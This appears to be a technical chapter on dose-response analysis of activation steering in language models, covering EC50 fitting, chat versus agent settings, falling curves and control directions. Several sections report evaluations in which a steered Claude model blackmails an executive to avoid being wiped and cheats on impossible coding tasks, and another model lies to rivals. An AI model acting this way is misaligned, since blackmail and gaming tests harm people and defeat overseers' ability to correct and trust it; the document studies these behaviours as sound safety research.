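The response is the change from the unsteered rate of 15%, so its fitted maximum is 69 points. Half of that takes the rate to 50%, which the curve reaches at a strength of 0.035, the EC50. The EC50 differs slightly from the midpoint $m$, which is measured from the lower plateau of 4% instead of the unsteered 15%. The two agree when the unsteered model is already at the lower plateau, but papers often call the midpoint the EC50 without checking that it is.

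Steering at the EC50 of 0.035 raises the average feature value to 7.5, or 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The model reaches such values without steering, so the result is relevant to its normal behaviour. If the rate had stayed at 15% up to a strength of 0.08 and then jumped, the sweep would show only that a tester can force the answer.

If the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt gives one fixed answer at each dose, and it may flip from FALSE to TRUE at a single tipping point. The smooth curve then shows the share of prompts that have flipped. Its midpoint is close to the median tipping point, and its slope reflects how much the tipping points differ between prompts. The slope therefore doesn't show whether the model shifts gradually on a single prompt. To check that, the tester can measure the log-odds of TRUE against FALSE, which change before the answer does.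 Log-odds also reveal changes when the rate of TRUE answers is near 0% or 100% and has little room to move.

An EC50 needs a confidence interval, and a common way to compute one is the bootstrap. Researchers randomly draw as many prompts as the test set contains, allowing repeats, and refit the curve to the results for those prompts at all doses. They do this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the EC50s as the interval. If many refits put the EC50 above the highest dose, the data support only a lower bound.

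The choice of doses matters as much as the number of prompts. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, fitted a curve only if the sweep had at least five doses, the highest was at least four times the lowest, and the fitted midpoint lay between them. The five positive doses in the table meet these criteria. Two doses of 0.09 and 0.10 would have given rates of 82% and 83%, which almost any midpoint below 0.09 could produce. Pinto applied the criteria to 25 pairs of sweeps from an earlier study, each covering two settings, and only one pair met them. Because the EC50 is unknown in advance, a small pilot with widely spaced doses, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, can show where to place the others.

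The logistic curve is a convenient choice with some theoretical support. Pinto cites a result by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that a simplified model's response to steering follows a hyperbolic tangent, which is a rescaled logistic curve. But when Pinto refitted five pairs of curves with five different S-shapes, the logistic fitted best for only one pair. The direction of the difference between the two curves in a pair never changed, but its size varied up to threefold. An EC50 from a single family of curves is therefore less precise than its bootstrap interval suggests, because the interval doesn't include uncertainty about the curve's shape.

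### "Desperate" and "calm" in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues ran sweeps on behaviours that matter for safety. To find a direction for each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and told it never to name the emotion. They averaged the hidden states over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the components that varied most in neutral dialogues, because these had sometimes affected the directions' values for reasons unrelated to emotion.

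In one test, the model plays an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It reads that it is about to be wiped and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers counted how often it blackmailed him. They used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised such tests so readily that it never blackmailed him. Another test gave the model programming tasks whose requirements it could not honestly meet, and the researchers counted how often it cheated (known as reward hacking), for example by writing code that exploited a pattern in the test cases.

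The table shows results for one blackmail scenario and one programming task, which was to sum a list of numbers impossibly fast. Steering strengths are fractions of the residual stream's average norm.

| Strength | Blackmail, "desperate" | Blackmail, "calm" | Cheating, "desperate" | Cheating, "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0% | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 22% | 22% | 30% | 30% |
| +0.05 | 72% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

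As the steering strength increased from −0.10 to +0.10, cheating across seven programming tasks rose from about 5% to about 70% with "desperate" and fell from about 65% to about 10% with "calm". Sofroniew and colleagues describe the first change as fourteen-fold, but that compares the two ends of the sweep, and the increase over the unsteered model is smaller. The paper gives the 22% figure for a single scenario, whereas Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives it for a suite of similar scenarios.

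These effects are large, and in both tests they reverse when the sign of the steering is reversed. Steering with "desperate" raised the blackmail rate by 50 points in one direction and lowered it by only 22 in the other, but this asymmetry means little because the rate could not fall below zero.

The study reports rates at each strength rather than a fitted curve, so it gives no EC50, and the three blackmail rates for "desperate" aren't enough to determine one. A logistic curve can pass through 22% and 72% with plateaus at 0% and 75% or at 0% and 100%, but the EC50 is 0.018 in the first case and 0.039 in the second. At −0.05, the two curves predict blackmail rates of about 0.5% and 3%, and a test with 50 runs could easily find no blackmail in either case.

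The study also contains the kind of gradient Hill had in mind. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, with 50 runs each, the versions that produced more blackmail tended to have higher "desperate" values before the model began to answer. The prompts also differed in other ways, so this correlation could have another cause. The steering results make it more credible that the feature contributes to blackmail, because they show the same relationship when only the steering strength changes.

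It is less clear whether the doses stay within the feature's natural range. Sofroniew and colleagues report each emotion direction's average cosine similarity with the hidden state just before the answer, over a set of emotional and neutral prompts. The averages ranged from about −0.04 to +0.05 across all 171 emotions, and "desperate" averaged −0.01. Steering at +0.05 adds 5% of the hidden state's length, which raises the cosine by about 0.05 and would bring "desperate" to roughly 0.04, near the averages of the most active emotions. Steering at +0.10 would bring it to about 0.09, well above all of the averages. But single prompts in the blackmail test may go much higher than these averages. The study reports the natural values for those prompts in standard deviations and the steering doses as fractions of length, and it gives no conversion between the two.

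A dose within the natural range can still have unnatural timing. In the unsteered transcripts, the "desperate" value rose at particular moments, such as when the model reasoned that it had seven minutes left, and fell afterwards. Sofroniew and colleagues steered throughout the evaluation, which kept the value raised in passages where it would normally be low.

For comparison, they swept other emotion directions. "Happy" and "sad" both made blackmail less common, which suggests that unpleasantness alone doesn't produce it. Subtracting "nervous" made it more common. Directions for emotions that a speaker conceals had modest or insignificant effects. "Angry" raised the rate only up to a certain strength, and steering with "calm" at −0.10 often led the model to expose the affair to the whole company instead of blackmailing anyone. The paper reports no sweep with random directions and no test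 of general abilities at these strengths, and it does not measure how much else the steering changed. The transcripts it prints are mostly coherent, if sometimes frantic.

The sweep also doesn't show what the "desperate" direction represents. *Emotion Concepts* takes it to encode an emotion concept, partly because the stories never name the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this reasoning with a classifier that only averaged fixed vectors for individual words. Removing every text that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered its score by only about one point, so ordinary vocabulary can carry the signal. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) suggests that the directions may track kinds of situation, which people happen to describe in emotional language. A direction for "trapped, with time running out" could produce the same dose-response curve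 as one for desperation, so a steeper curve or more doses would not distinguish the two interpretations.

### The same direction in chat and in an agent

An EC50 also depends on the setting. Researchers usually calibrate steering on single chat messages, but developers increasingly run models as agents, which reason, call tools and read the results in a loop. Pinto compared the two settings using refusal directions. Pinto gave models the same 200 task instructions either as a plain message or inside an agent prompt with dummy tools, and counted a refusal only if it was coherent. The results here come from the sweeps that increased refusal.

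A common way to compare settings is to choose one dose and divide the effect in the agent by the effect in chat. A ratio above 1 makes the model an "amplifier" and a ratio below 1 an "attenuator". The trouble is that the ratio can change with the dose. Suppose the response in chat can reach 100 points and gets halfway at a dose of 30. In the agent, it gets halfway at a dose of 20 but can reach only 85 points, because the agent refuses 15% of the requests without steering. With equally steep curves, the effects are:

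| Dose | Chat | Agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 points | 23 points | 4.8 |
| 30 | 50 points | 75 points | 1.5 |
| 50 | 98 points | 85 points | 0.86 |

The agent responds at lower doses but has less room to respond, so a single ratio can't describe both differences. A tester who tried only the lowest dose would conclude that the agent is almost five times as sensitive, but testing only the highest dose would suggest that steering works less well there.

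Pinto found such reversals. The next table gives the fitted curves' midpoints, which the paper uses as EC50s, and 95% intervals for the difference. The ratios come from an analysis that Pinto specified before adding Gemma.

| Model | Chat EC50 | Agent EC50 | Difference | Agent as share of chat | Ratio of effects, by dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8 | 5.9 | +1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) | 121% | 0.07 to 1.11 |
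| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | −0.2 (−1.3 to 0.8) | 99% | 0.91 to 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −12.4 (−13.7 to −10.9) | 63% | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −886 (−945 to −806) | 62% | – |

All three models with ratios were attenuators at some doses and amplifiers at others. Models with opposite shifts could also have almost the same ratio. Llama needed about a fifth more steering in the agent to reach its midpoint, while the larger Qwen model needed over a third less. Yet Llama's ratio was 1.00 at a dose of 9, and the larger Qwen model's was 1.04 at a dose of 53. A ratio near 1 at one dose therefore doesn't show that steering carries over unchanged.

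The doses here are raw lengths, not fractions of the residual stream's length, which is why Gemma's numbers are so large. Gemma's shift of 886 is about 70 times Qwen's 12.4, but the two are nearly identical as fractions of each model's chat EC50. Dividing each chat EC50 by the model's residual length reduced the spread between models from 479-fold to 22-fold. Residual length is therefore a much better unit than raw length, but a dose of 0.05 residual lengths still doesn't have the same potency in every model.

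Differences in hidden-state length don't explain the shifts between settings either. In the five comparisons where Pinto measured length, the hidden states were 9–14% shorter in the agent than in chat, so the same push was relatively larger in the agent. That should lower the agent's EC50 in every model, but Llama's rose.

The evidence that shifts can go both ways is weaker than it looks in the table, because it depends on Llama alone. When Pinto left out the highest doses, where the direction's effect was no longer clearly different from that of random directions, Llama's shift was +1.4, but its interval ran from just below zero to +1.6. Pinto also notes that the design was more likely to miss upward shifts than downward ones. Pinto excluded a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, because its response in the agent collapsed at high doses, which made the fitted midpoint meaningless.

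Besides the agent's tools and format, the settings differed in that only the chat prompt included a directive encouraging compliance. This directive could make refusal harder to induce in chat, which could partly explain why the agent EC50s were lower in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma, but not why Llama's was higher.

A dose chosen in chat may be too strong or too weak for steering an agent. Pinto tried to predict the shift without a full sweep, using a measure that had ranked the earlier models perfectly. The measure predicted that Gemma's EC50 would be higher in the agent, but the sweep showed that it was lower. For now, the dependable method is to repeat the sweep in the setting where the steering will be used.

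### When the curve is flat

If a sweep shows no effect at any dose, the behaviour may not depend on the feature, but a tester should first rule out a poor range of doses, a ceiling effect and a badly estimated direction.

A poorly chosen dose range is the easiest problem to fix. In an earlier study of chat and agents, three model families yielded no ratio because their responses were at a ceiling or a floor. Using doses that covered the transition, Pinto calculated a ratio in every case examined and concluded that the earlier gaps came from the choice of doses, not the models. If all the doses lie above the transition, the curve is flat at a high level, and only a comparison with the unsteered model reveals the effect.

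With a true ceiling, the unsteered model already shows the behaviour almost every time, so a positive push can barely raise the rate. If a model refuses 98% of a set of requests, even a perfect refusal direction can add only 2 percentage points. A negative push should still lower the rate, and a positive one may raise the log-odds of refusing. The tester can also switch to requests that the model refuses about half the time.

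Estimating the steering direction from too few examples can make the EC50 look too high. A mean difference from a limited sample is the true difference plus sampling error, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the error can be larger than the true difference. Suppose the hidden state has 4,096 entries, each with variance 1 within a class, and the true mean difference has length 4. With $n$ examples per class, the squared length of the error averages $2 \times 4{,}096 / n$. For 100 examples this is 82, compared with 16 for the true difference, so the estimated direction has a cosine of about $\sqrt{16/98} = 0.40$ with the true one. If the error has no effect on the behaviour, a push along the estimated direction has the same effect as a push 40% as large along the true direction, and the measured EC50 is 2.5 times too high. A sweep that ends below this inflated EC50 will look nearly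 flat.

The tester doesn't know the true direction, but can split the examples at random into two halves and extract a direction from each. The halves share the true difference and have separate errors, so the cosine $r$ between them shows how much of each estimate is reproducible. The cosine between the full estimate and the direction it would approach with unlimited data is then approximately

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1 + r}}$$

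With 100 examples per class, the two halves here have a cosine of about 0.09, which gives $c = 0.40$. With 5,000 per class, the cosine is 0.83 and $c$ is 0.95. Repeating the split several times gives a steadier value of $r$. If $r$ is low, the flat curve is weak evidence about the model, and the next step is to collect more examples and rerun the sweep.

If $r$ is high, sampling error is not the problem, but both halves can still give the same wrong direction. For example, if most of the true statements in the data are longer than the false ones, every subsample will contain the same mixture of truth and length. A probe's weights can also be very stable but still steer poorly, for the reasons given in the previous section. The tester should therefore extract the direction again from differently worded examples and, if the first sweep used a probe, try the mean difference. Pinto did a similar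 check in one model by extracting the refusal direction from agent prompts instead of chat prompts. The EC50 for inducing refusal was still lower in the agent, so the shift was not due only to using a direction from chat.

| Explanation for a flat curve | Unsteered rate | Directions from two halves | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses miss the transition | Anywhere | Agree | A wider range of doses |
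| Ceiling or floor | Near 100% or 0% | Agree | The opposite sign, log-odds or different prompts |
| Badly estimated direction | Anywhere | Disagree | More examples |
| Model insensitive to this direction at this site | In the middle | Agree | Another layer, other tokens or another way of extracting the direction |

Calling a curve flat also requires enough data. With 50 prompts per dose and a rate near 50%, the difference between the steered and unsteered rates has a standard error of about 10 points if the two samples are independent. Such a sweep could miss a 15-point effect, which would be important if the behaviour were blackmail. Using the same prompts at every dose usually reduces the error, and 800 independent prompts per dose would reduce it to 2.5 points. It is useful to report the largest effect consistent with the data, for example "no change greater than 5 points at strengths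 up to 0.10".

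## Reading a curve that rises and then falls

A sweep that reaches high doses often produces a curve that rises, peaks and then falls. The results at lower doses are still evidence that the feature causes the behaviour. Two cups of coffee may speed up someone's typing and ten may slow it down by making their hands shake, but the coffee causes both changes. However, the claim that more of the feature produces more of the behaviour is false above the peak, and a tester who doesn't know why the curve fell can't be sure what the rise shows.

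### When one word replaces another

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. This step alone can make a token's probability fall while its logit is still rising, because other tokens' logits may be rising faster.

Suppose a tester steers a model towards joy at dose $a$, and only three tokens can come next. Their logits are $-3 + 2a$ for "ecstatic", $a$ for "happy", and a constant 2 for "the".

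| Dose $a$ | "ecstatic" | "happy" | Both joyful words | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 11.8% | 12.4% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 25.9% | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| 2.5 | 27.4% | 45.2% | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A token's probability rises as long as its logit grows faster than the average growth rate of all the logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The logit of "happy" grows by 1 per unit of dose. At $a = 0$ the average growth rate is only 0.13, because "the" has most of the probability and its logit doesn't grow. The average reaches 1 at $a = 2.5$, and beyond that "ecstatic" raises it further, so the probability of "happy" falls.

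A tester who counted only the word "happy" would wrongly conclude that strong steering makes the model less joyful if the total probability of all words expressing joy keeps rising while the text stays fluent. The tester can avoid this mistake by adding up the probabilities of all those words or having a judge score the whole answer.

Keyword counts carry the same risk. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered SAE features to make models refuse requests, and their keyword classifier caught only 57.5% of refusals because it missed the softly worded ones. If stronger steering also softened the wording of refusals, the counted rate could fall while the true rate rose.

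### What theory predicts

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that in a simplified model, single tokens generally behave like "happy". The vocabulary splits into separate concepts, such as lower-case and capital letters, and each context contains tokens from only one of them. A token's probability depends only on the context's concept, and is higher when the token belongs to that concept. The model assigns each context a freely chosen vector, maps vectors linearly to logits, and reproduces the probabilities in its training data exactly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely match a fixed set of tokens.

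The steering vector is the mean difference between $q$ contexts with the target concept (the set $P$) and $q$ contexts without it (the set $N$). Each token's logit then changes in a straight line as the dose rises. Apart from a constant that all tokens share, which softmax ignores, the slope for token $z$ is

$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in P} \log p(z \mid c_i) - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in N} \log p(z \mid c_i)$$

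where $p(z \mid c_i)$ is the token's probability after context $c_i$. In the example above, the slopes are 2, 1 and 0.

Every token's probability has a single peak, except for tokens with the highest or lowest slope. Tokens of the target concept peak at higher doses than the others, and those with the highest slope never peak. The total probability of the target concept always rises, along an S-shaped curve. The theorem writes this curve as a hyperbolic tangent with an unevenly stretched dose axis. Because any probability can be written that way, the main result is that the total never falls. In the joy example, the log-odds of the two joyful words grow by about 1 per unit of dose at $a = 0$ and by almost 2 at $a = 6$, so the curve isn't exactly logistic.

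The guarantee covers only the concept used to extract the steering vector. Any other concept disappears at both extremes of steering strength unless it contains a token with the highest or lowest slope, so its total probability can rise and then fall. For example, steering with a direction extracted from flattery might first make answers more polite and then replace politeness with flattery. A politeness score would then rise and fall even if it counted every polite word.

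Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived what steering does to the model's loss, the penalty it pays for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. For small doses $\alpha$, the increase is

$$\Delta \text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2 \times \text{average variance of } M$$

The variance is taken over the tokens the model might produce in each context. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. A push in either direction therefore raises the loss, and the curve is U-shaped around zero. In the joy example, the loss rises by 0.0006 nats at a dose of 0.1 and by 0.0027 at 0.2, about four times as much. The effect on the concept only roughly doubles, so small doses add the least loss relative to their effect.

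Their result for very large doses applies to real transformers, which normalise the final state, rescaling it to a standard length, before computing the logits. As the push grows, the original state makes up a smaller part of the total. For the state (2, 1, 5) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from earlier, the cosine similarity is 0.37 without steering, 0.92 after a push of 10 and 0.999 after a push of 100. After normalisation, almost nothing of the prompt is left, so the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the question, and the loss levels off. A push of 5% or 10% of the state's length is far from this limit.

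Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters, using 12 concepts. Single tokens showed the predicted peaks across models and concepts. The loss was U-shaped around zero in every model and flattened at large doses.

The evidence for the S-shaped concept curve is weaker. The test sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every steering strength, and another language model judged whether the concept was present. The prediction was right more often than wrong. The curves were cleaner for joy than for lying, and steering early layers gave poorer results. At some strengths, the most likely token was a punctuation mark and the text degenerated.

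The judge also affected the shape of the curve. As steering towards "evil" increased, Gemma 3 1B's score rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions, with examples of near misses, removed much of this rise. Under the original instructions, the judge accepted any related word even if the sentence made no sense, so a score that stays high at large doses doesn't show that the model is still writing sensibly.

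### When the model does something else instead

A behaviour can also become rarer because a more extreme one replaces it. In the blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering with "angry" raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about +0.025, and the rate fell beyond that. Sofroniew and colleagues read the transcripts and found that at +0.10 the model responded with rage and told the whole company about the executive's affair, which left it with no secret to use as a threat. The scoring counted only blackmail, so these runs looked like an improvement.

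Subtracting "calm" at −0.10 often had the same result. Across six versions of the prompt run without steering, some runs with unusually low "calm" values also did not count as blackmail because the model had emailed the entire company instead, so the switch is not just an artefact of strong steering.

When a model switches behaviours, its outputs remain coherent and a new behaviour becomes common as the old one declines. Here the evidence for a switch comes from transcripts. The plots show only the blackmail rate, so it isn't clear whether exposures of the secret account for the whole decline, and Sofroniew and colleagues say only that extreme anger appears to disrupt planning. Counting exposures at every strength would settle whether they do. If the combined rate of blackmail and exposure kept rising, the claim that anger makes the model misuse the secret would fit the whole curve, and the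 narrower claim that anger makes it blackmail would fit only the lower doses.

### When the text falls apart

At high enough doses, a model produces repetition or gibberish that doesn't show any behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tracked this across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, personas such as pirates, misaligned behaviours such as deception, public figures and formatting habits. They steered one layer with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 gave each answer separate scores for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

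Trait scores typically rose with the steering coefficient, peaked at low to moderate values, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell steadily and approached zero at the largest coefficients. Over all trials, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. A minority of traits, mostly format and style, scored higher with stronger steering. This may be because an answer can be double-spaced, for example, without making sense.

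Coherence fell steadily across so many behaviours that its loss probably explains many falling curves, but the study used one model, one layer and one judge. Each coefficient multiplies the behaviour's own mean-difference vector, and these vectors differ in length, so a peak at a lower coefficient doesn't prove that a behaviour is more fragile. For a "vegan" persona, directions computed from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while larger datasets allowed stronger steering. Sampling error in the directions from few examples could explain this.

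A low score can mean that the steering was too weak or too strong. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment increased over the lower strengths they tested but declined at higher ones, where the outputs also degenerated. Their score counts a harmful answer only if it passes a coherence threshold, so the score has to be low once most answers are incoherent, whatever the direction represents.

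Discarding incoherent answers can make steering look more effective than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 prompts produce the behaviour without steering. At a high dose, 60 answers are coherent and 45 of those show the behaviour. The rate is 45% of all answers but 75% of the coherent ones. All 45 may come from prompts that produced the behaviour without steering. If so, steering added no new cases and only made 40 answers incoherent, 5 that would have shown the behaviour and 35 that would not. Comparing each prompt's answers with and without steering would reveal this, as would reporting the incoherent share next to the rate.

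Khan and colleagues automatically removed answers that had fewer than five tokens, repeated a token more than 15 times in a row, or had an average log-probability below −5 per token under the unsteered model. This filter removed about 24% of the answers at layer 20. Such rules take little compute and apply equally at every dose. The probability rule could discard fluent answers that are unusual for the unsteered model, but its threshold is lenient, equivalent to a typical token probability of only 0.7%.

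Coherence is an incomplete measure of damage, so a dose that keeps the text readable may already have harmed the model's reasoning. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) compared the coherence and accuracy of steered answers in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Answers with coherence scores near 1 were 30–35% accurate, while those with a score of 5 were 70–90% accurate. Across individual answers, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.3, so many fluent answers were wrong.

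Coherence can also serve as a common scale for comparing methods. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the strength at which each method lowers coherence to the same target, then compares the traits at those strengths. The search repeatedly halves a range of strengths, which works only if coherence declines steadily as the dose increases.

### When the fitted curve turns upside down

A fall can also make an EC50 unreliable, as Pinto's sweep of OLMo-2-7B shows. The model was running as an agent, and the steering was meant to make it refuse. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible change, the response fell from 0.995 at dose 30 to −0.005 at dose 43. Only 23% of answers were still coherent at dose 30, and 1% at dose 43. Pinto leaves incoherent answers out of the fit, so the final point is based on about two of 199 tasks.

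A logistic curve can't rise and then fall. For the agent, the fitting program returned a curve that falls from 0.727 to 0, with its midpoint at a dose of 37.1, between two tested doses and past the collapse. The midpoint in chat was 16.7, so the fit implied that the agent needed 20.4 more units of steering than chat. But the measured response first crossed 0.5 at a dose 3.6 units lower in the agent than in chat.

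Pinto accepts neither number and treats the shift as impossible to determine from these data. The shift's sign was consistent in only a quarter of 56 alternative analyses, compared with about 93% or more for the pairs of curves that passed the study's check on the range of doses. Pinto argues that shifts occur in both directions, and leaving this result out weakened that argument because it was the largest upward shift in the study.

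Comparing the fitted midpoint with the first crossing is an easy way to catch this failure. Among Pinto's eight pairs of curves, the two methods disagreed about the direction of the shift in both pairs that had failed the range check and in none of the six that had passed. Eight pairs are too few to estimate how often the comparison would miss a problem. Khan and colleagues record the lowest tested dose that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, which requires no fitting, so a collapse at higher doses doesn't affect their estimate.

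### Dropping high doses after the fact

Once a curve has turned, labelling the highest doses "degradation" and describing only the rest requires evidence. A sweep in Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows why. Gemma-2-9B had a secret bit, 0 or 1, and instructions to tell allies the truth about it and lie to rivals. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the true bit in both kinds of conversation, then steered along the probe's direction at layer 32 in conversations with rivals.

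The table shows how often the model told a rival the truth in the 504 trials where the bit was 1. Doses are multiples of the residual stream's median length, applied at a single token.

| Dose | Truthful answers |
|---|---|
| −1.37 | 36.5% |
| 0 | 41.9% |
| +0.69 | 52.4% |
| +1.37 | 43.1% |

The rate rose steadily up to +0.69 and then fell. Jayabahu attributes the fall to the usual degradation at large doses, but says that the full curve fails the paper's own three criteria for steering. The response had to change steadily with the dose, move answers the right way when the sign of the push followed the true bit, and look different when the sign did not. Failing the last criterion means little, because the two kinds of push are identical when the bit is 1, and the model never told the truth when the bit was 0. Failing to change steadily is more serious, because the 9.3-point fall after +0.69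 was almost as large as the 10.5-point rise from the unsteered rate, so a tester can't dismiss one as noise and accept the other.

Degradation is possible, but other results from the experiment don't fit it well. In the 496 trials where the bit was 0, the model lied every time, even at +1.37. If the push had reduced it to guessing, it would have told the truth in about half of them. The direction from another probe, which was trained only on conversations with allies, raised the truthful rate to 86% at +0.69 and to 93% at its highest, so very large pushes at this layer don't always degrade the response. There was no text to check for coherence, because Jayabahu took whichever of the two permitted letters had the higher probability. The probability that the model gave to all other tokens would have been a useful substitute.

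Cutting a curve at its peak also makes random results look orderly. Suppose steering has no effect and five doses give five different rates by chance. The rates will rise with every dose in only 1 of 120 sweeps on average. If the tester drops every dose after the highest rate and accepts any rising curve with at least three doses left, an average of 17 in 120 sweeps will pass, or about one in seven.

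The cut is much safer when it doesn't depend on the behaviour under test. Khan and colleagues decided before their analysis to exclude any condition in which most doses produced degenerate text, which removed one layer of their smaller Gemma model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest dose before clear degeneration, then choosing the dose below it that brings out the concept most without raising the loss past a set limit. This is a sensible way to choose a steering strength, but the chosen dose needs to be tested on new prompts, for the same reason a chosen layer does.

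### Deciding what a fall means

The following procedure separates the possible causes:

1. Before the sweep, use pilot prompts to fix the highest valid dose. The rule should ignore the target behaviour. For example, at least 95% of answers must be coherent, and different questions must still get different answers.
2. At every dose, including zero, sort all answers into the target behaviour, a named alternative, other coherent answers and incoherent ones. Keep all of them in the denominator.
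3. If the target behaviour declines, add doses around the turn and read about 30 outputs on each side of it without knowing which dose produced them. Thirty outputs have a 96% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in one in ten. If a new behaviour appears, define it and score the whole sweep again.
4. Fit a curve only within the valid range, and check its midpoint against the first crossing. If they clearly disagree, report the measured rates without an EC50. Plot the doses outside the range too, and mark them.

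Here is a made-up blackmail sweep with 100 runs per dose:

| Dose | Blackmail | Exposes the secret | Other coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 60 | 5 | 34 | 1 |
| 0.06 | 35 | 55 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 80 |

The blackmail rate falls between 0.03 and 0.06 because the model switches to exposing the secret, and again between 0.06 and 0.12 because its text becomes incoherent. If the pilot gave similar coherence figures, the 95% rule excludes only the dose of 0.12, so the first fall is inside the valid range and belongs in the result. Discarding the incoherent runs would be misleading, because blackmail would then make up 5 of the 20 remaining runs at 0.12, or 25%, which is above the unsteered rate. The data support the claim that steering makes blackmail more common at 0.03, and that by 0.06 it mostly makes the model expose the secret.

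## Comparing the feature with control directions

Steering experiments need control directions, much as drug trials need placebos, because a large enough disturbance in almost any direction can change a model's answers. A smooth dose-response curve isn't enough to show that the feature caused the change, since the effects of a general disturbance can also grow smoothly with the dose.

*CogBias* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B away from four families of cognitive bias, such as favouring whichever option comes first. The share of biased answers fell steadily as the steering strength rose. The study also tested 100 random directions of equal length at one strength. On average, the learned directions lowered the share of biased answers by 12 percentage points and the random ones by 11. None of the eight differences, one for each model and family, was statistically significant, and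 in three of them the random directions did slightly better. Directions learned from one family also worked almost as well on the others. *CogBias* still describes the learned directions' advantage as systematic, which doesn't fit those three cases. The study used only 50 test samples per family, too few to detect a difference of a point or two, so a small advantage may exist.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) found a much clearer result for refusal. Directions built to make Llama-3.1-8B refuse requests raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts from just over 25% at the lowest of four doses to more than 90% at the two highest. With a random direction, the rate stayed between 16% and 18% at every dose.

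### What each control rules out

| Control | How the tester makes it | Explanation ruled out if the feature does better |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Draws a random number for each entry and rescales the result | Any push of this length would do |
| Direction inside the main activation subspace | Randomly combines the few directions along which hidden states vary most | Any push along the main lines of variation would do |
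| Shuffled-label direction | Rebuilds the direction after randomly swapping the labels within pairs of examples | The procedure yields effective directions whatever the labels |
| Direction matched by KL divergence | Takes any of these directions and adjusts its strength until it disturbs neutral text as much as the feature does | The feature only disturbs the model more |

A random direction is a weak control. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically about 0.014 (1 divided by the square root of 5,000), so it barely overlaps with the feature. It also lies mostly along directions in which real hidden states hardly vary.

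Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that pushing a hidden state in a random direction changed the model's predictions less than an equally long push in a direction that matched how real hidden states vary. Earlier work had reported that replacing a hidden state with an SAE's reconstruction changed the predictions far more than a random push of the same length, which seemed to be a serious defect of SAEs. Most of this excess disappeared when the more realistic directions were the baseline, although the result varied by layer. Lee and Heimersheim also warn against making a control by pushing the current state towards another state, because this subtracts part of the current state, and that subtraction alone has a large effect.

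Shuffling the labels tests whether a direction's effect depends on the labels being correct. Suppose each pair of examples contains an honest and a flattering answer to the same question. The tester flips a coin for each pair, swaps the two labels if it lands heads, and computes the mean difference again. The texts and the formula stay the same, but the labels no longer track honesty. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found that learned directions clearly outperformed shuffled-label directions, random directions of equal length, and directions matched by KL divergence.

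### Why equal length is not equal dose

Two pushes of the same length can disturb a model very differently. To see why, let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$ before steering. A small push of strength $c$ along the direction $v$ changes the token's logit by about $c\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the change per unit of strength. The softmax function then gives the new probabilities, and substituting them into the definition of KL divergence gives

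$$\text{KL} = \log\Big(\sum_i p_i\, e^{c\delta_i}\Big) - c\,\bar\delta, \qquad \bar\delta = \sum_i p_i \delta_i$$

For small $c$, the logarithm is approximately $c\bar\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,\text{Var}(\delta)$, where the variance weights each token by its probability. The terms with $\bar\delta$ cancel, which leaves

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\,\text{Var}(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v$$

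The Fisher information matrix $F$ is the local sensitivity matrix $G$ from the earlier formula for the best steering direction. For any direction, $v^\top F v$ measures how strongly a small push changes the logits of plausible tokens relative to each other. The value is zero for a push that raises every logit equally, because such a push doesn't change the softmax output. There is no term proportional to $c$ because the KL divergence is at its minimum when there is no push, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out.

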